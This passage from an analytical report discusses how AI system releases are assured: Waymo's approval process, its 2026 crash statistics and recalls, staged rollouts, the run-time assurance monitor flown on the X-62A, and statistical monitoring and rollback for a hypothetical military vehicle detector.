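| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how bad its results |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
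| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Pass marks for groups of scenarios, and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
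| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Known risks that remain, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service |

Analysts compare a new release with earlier ones mainly on predicted collision risk. To predict that risk, they combine data on real collisions and near-collisions, from tests and past operation, with simulations of how such events could have turned out. They compare the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and with the rates predicted for earlier releases, and try to trace any difference to particular engineering changes. Reviewers receive a separate report that tracks frequently measured indicators from one release to the next.

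Waymo therefore lets reviewers count driving data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant", and rely on them more or less depending on how much has changed. Deciding which data are relevant is the hardest part of the problem, and Favarò and colleagues give no rule for it.

Waymo's approval process has three levels. The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets before the evaluation began, makes the decision. Waymo doesn't use a formula to combine the twelve results, because it thinks a fully numerical total of such different risks isn't currently achievable. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked whole releases in the past.

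Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, saying that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. That may be so, but without the targets an outsider can't tell whether a release passed comfortably or barely, or whether Waymo has loosened them over time. Everyone in the approval chain also works for Waymo, as do the people who check the process independently of those who run it.

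### Waymo's record in 2026

Outsiders can at least look at what happened on the road. Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. For serious-injury crashes the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

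This is strong evidence about the average of all the releases that drove those miles, but weak evidence about any one of them. Quartz (2026) reported Waymo's total through March as over 220 million miles, so the fleet was driving roughly 17 million miles a month. At its average rate, it would have about one serious-injury crash every five or six months. A release that doubled that rate would still have about a 70% chance of going a month without a serious-injury crash. The fleet averages about 12 injury crashes of any severity a month, so a doubling of that rate would probably show up within a month.

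The crash figures also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. Waymo's first serious regression of this kind appeared in a release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

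Neither feature was faulty by itself, and a reviewer who examined only the changed part could easily have missed the problem. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. All the affected cars had new software by 17 November, eight weeks later. Nobody was hurt, but the cars received 12 citations.

The repair then raised the same question as the release. According to the filing, Waymo validated the repair before sending it out, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review came after Waymo said the repair was complete. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is looking into two cases in Austin from January 2026, among others. *La NHTSA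 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. The Reuters report and Waymo's reply can both be true if a later release fixed what the first repair did not.

Waymo's problems in freeway construction zones followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven cars that entered closed lanes near San Francisco on one day in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software from 16 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars were in eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California's vehicle regulator called driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to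 public safety" and barred them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall before it had finished a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

The good crash record is consistent with the ban, because a fleet can have few crashes per million miles and still handle one uncommon situation badly. An edition of Waymo's safety data page with figures through December 2025 compared the cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so its benchmarks could not show whether the cars were safe on freeways.

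The recalls show that Waymo's pre-release review let through at least one release with a new fault, and that a validated repair can leave a problem unsolved. That isn't enough to conclude that the pre-release tests don't work, because outsiders see only the faults the review missed and don't know how many it caught. They also can't tell from the eleven incidents in the autumn whether the June repair helped, because the recall documents and news reports don't give the number of closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it.

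Waymo could settle some of this by publishing its predicted collision rates. The company says that data from after a release confirm what the review predicted, but nobody outside Waymo can check that without those rates.

### Releasing a version to part of the fleet

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a version, it also decides how to release it. The board can exclude difficult conditions, such as denser fog, or introduce the release gradually. It can also cap the miles the fleet may drive and divide them among cities. Each restriction narrows the claim that the tests have to support.

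The army could do the same with terrain. Version B did better than A in desert and worse in forest, so the army could put B on aircraft that fly over desert and keep A for forest. Together, the two versions would find 95.5% of vehicles on the test's mix of terrain, more than either finds alone. The tests would then need to show only that B is good enough in desert, where most of the evidence on B comes from. The army should confirm the split on new images, since it picked the better version for each terrain after seeing the results. It would also have to maintain two versions and make sure crews know which one they have.

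Capping use can reduce the testing needed to keep the expected number of mistakes within the same limit. Suppose the fleet normally meets 100 ambulances a month. At the required limit of one misread ambulance in 1,000, the army would expect at most 0.1 mistakes a month. If a trial release will meet only ten ambulances, a limit of 1 in 100 gives the same expected number, and showing that limit takes 299 clean passes instead of 2,995. But the people in those ten ambulances may face ten times the risk that the requirement allows.

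A limited release is also a test. The army could put B on a tenth of its aircraft for the first quarter of the month, and extend it to the rest only if nothing looks wrong. If this trial distinguished good versions from bad as accurately as the earlier test did, the expected value would be about 4.9, nearly double that of fielding B everywhere at once. That is a generous assumption, because flying a few aircraft for a week probably won't reveal that a detector misses slightly more trucks.

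### Run-time assurance and the X-62A

Limits on use keep a new version out of untested situations. Run-time assurance allows the version to operate in them, but a simpler, separately verified monitor overrides the AI when it is about to leave safe bounds.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built such a monitor and flew it on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. The monitor needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight, and a function h that stays positive as long as the aircraft is within its limits. For a minimum altitude, h could be the height above that altitude. The monitor repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately, and calculates

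safety margin = the smaller of (lowest h during the manoeuvre) and (h_b at its end).

The second function, h_b, is positive only in states where the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Suppose the aircraft is in a dive, 300 metres above its minimum altitude, and pulling out would use up 250 metres. The margin is then 50 metres, provided the manoeuvre ends in a safe state with at least that much to spare. When the aircraft is well inside its limits, the monitor leaves the pilot's commands unchanged. As the margin approaches zero, the monitor blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the manoeuvre has full control.

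The team tested 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and location. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in some scenarios, and the monitor kept the aircraft within them in all 14. These successes alone would be weak evidence, because a monitor that failed in 19% of such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing all 14. The main evidence for the monitor is the mathematical proof, and the flights check that the proof's assumptions roughly hold on a real aircraft.

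With the monitor in place, tests of an AI pilot need to show only that it flies well enough to be useful, not that it never dives too low. The evidence about altitude comes from testing the monitor, and most of it should remain valid when developers retrain the AI, because the monitor applies the same limits to commands from any source. However, a human was flying in these 14 scenarios, and an AI might issue rapid or odd commands that no human would. That is a reason to repeat some of the flights with an AI pilot, but not to repeat them all after every update.

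The X-62A has also flown with AI in control, and its software changed quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the Air Force's own account, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency.) Less than a year after the team first installed AI agents, the X-62A flew a simulated dogfight against a piloted F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

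No test programme could have collected thousands of trials on each of those versions. Safety pilots on board protected the aircraft. They could disengage the AI without relying on it, and never had to during the dogfights. The team also started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. Each flight therefore depended on the claim that a pilot could recover from whatever the new software did, which is much easier to support than a claim that the software was safe.

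*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a similar combination for a proposed test in which a neural network would fly as a wingman. A run-time monitor would prevent collisions, a safety pilot would stand ready to take over, and the team would plan every scenario and simulate it first. The analysis covers only the flight test, and an operational aircraft would need a broader one.

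Moving from such tests to service is harder because an uncrewed fighter has no safety pilot and must rely more on automatic limits. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler reports that tests in April 2026 included improved rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users, but does not say how often the rules intervened. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook treats the X-62A as a stand-in, a late step between small drones and the aircraft that will finally carry the software. Testers would need to check the monitor's behavior on an F-16 again on an aircraft that handles differently.

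Run-time assurance works well for altitude because a short formula can define "too low". No such formula can define an ambulance in an aerial image, which is why the army needs a learned detector. The army could still add a simple rule that a second person must check any report from within 500 metres of a listed hospital before it goes forward. Testers can verify that rule once and keep it each time the detector is retrained. The rule doesn't protect ambulances on the open road, so the detector's own tests still have to cover them.

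### Monitoring and returning to an earlier version

If B turns out to be worse than expected, the army can go back to A, provided that somebody notices. Suppose B's success rate in service is 88% instead of the 93% that the army expected. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a one-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the army needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.93 × 0.07) + 0.84 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.05]² ≈ 190

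confirmed vehicles. A confirmed vehicle is one that the army knows was there by some other means, such as a ground patrol.

At ten confirmed vehicles a week, collecting 190 takes 19 weeks, and with monthly retraining the army will be about four versions past B by then. One month supplies about 43 confirmed vehicles, only enough to detect a fall of about 11 points or more. Combining results from successive versions gives more data but could hide one bad version among several good ones. Repeating the same test every week would add false alarms.

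Waymo found its school-bus problem far sooner because a single event was enough to reveal it. A car that drives past an extended stop arm has clearly made an error, and its own sensors record it, whereas a detector that misses a truck produces no record of the truck. Monitoring therefore works much better for obvious failures than for a gradual loss of accuracy, so the army should design its pre-release tests around the failures that monitoring will be slow to find.

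The army can get an earlier warning by running version A in the background on the same live images. The two versions disagreed on 9% of the stored vehicles. If they disagree on 20% in service, something has changed, and the army can see this without needing confirmed vehicles. This check won't catch new camouflage that works against both versions.

Returning to an earlier version isn't always the right response. Waymo's filing on the school buses describes a new software update instead of a return to the release before August. For the problem in construction zones, the company withdrew the cars from freeways. That recall covered freeway-capable systems produced since 2022, so there may have been no earlier release free of the problem. An old version can also lack a security fix or support for a new camera, and operators used to B would have to relearn A's weaknesses.

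Where going back does work, it is more valuable the sooner it happens. In the earlier calculation, an unacceptable version did 40 units of harm over a month. If the harm builds up evenly and the army returns to A after a quarter of the month, the harm drops to 10 units. Fielding B at once is then worth 7 units, while testing it first is worth 6.35. The further test is no longer worthwhile if the army can reliably detect a bad version and remove it within about 12 days. To notice a 5-point fall that quickly, the army would have to confirm about 110 vehicles a week instead of ten. Even then, returning to A would not undo an attack on an ambulance, so the army should still fly the ambulance tests before it releases B.
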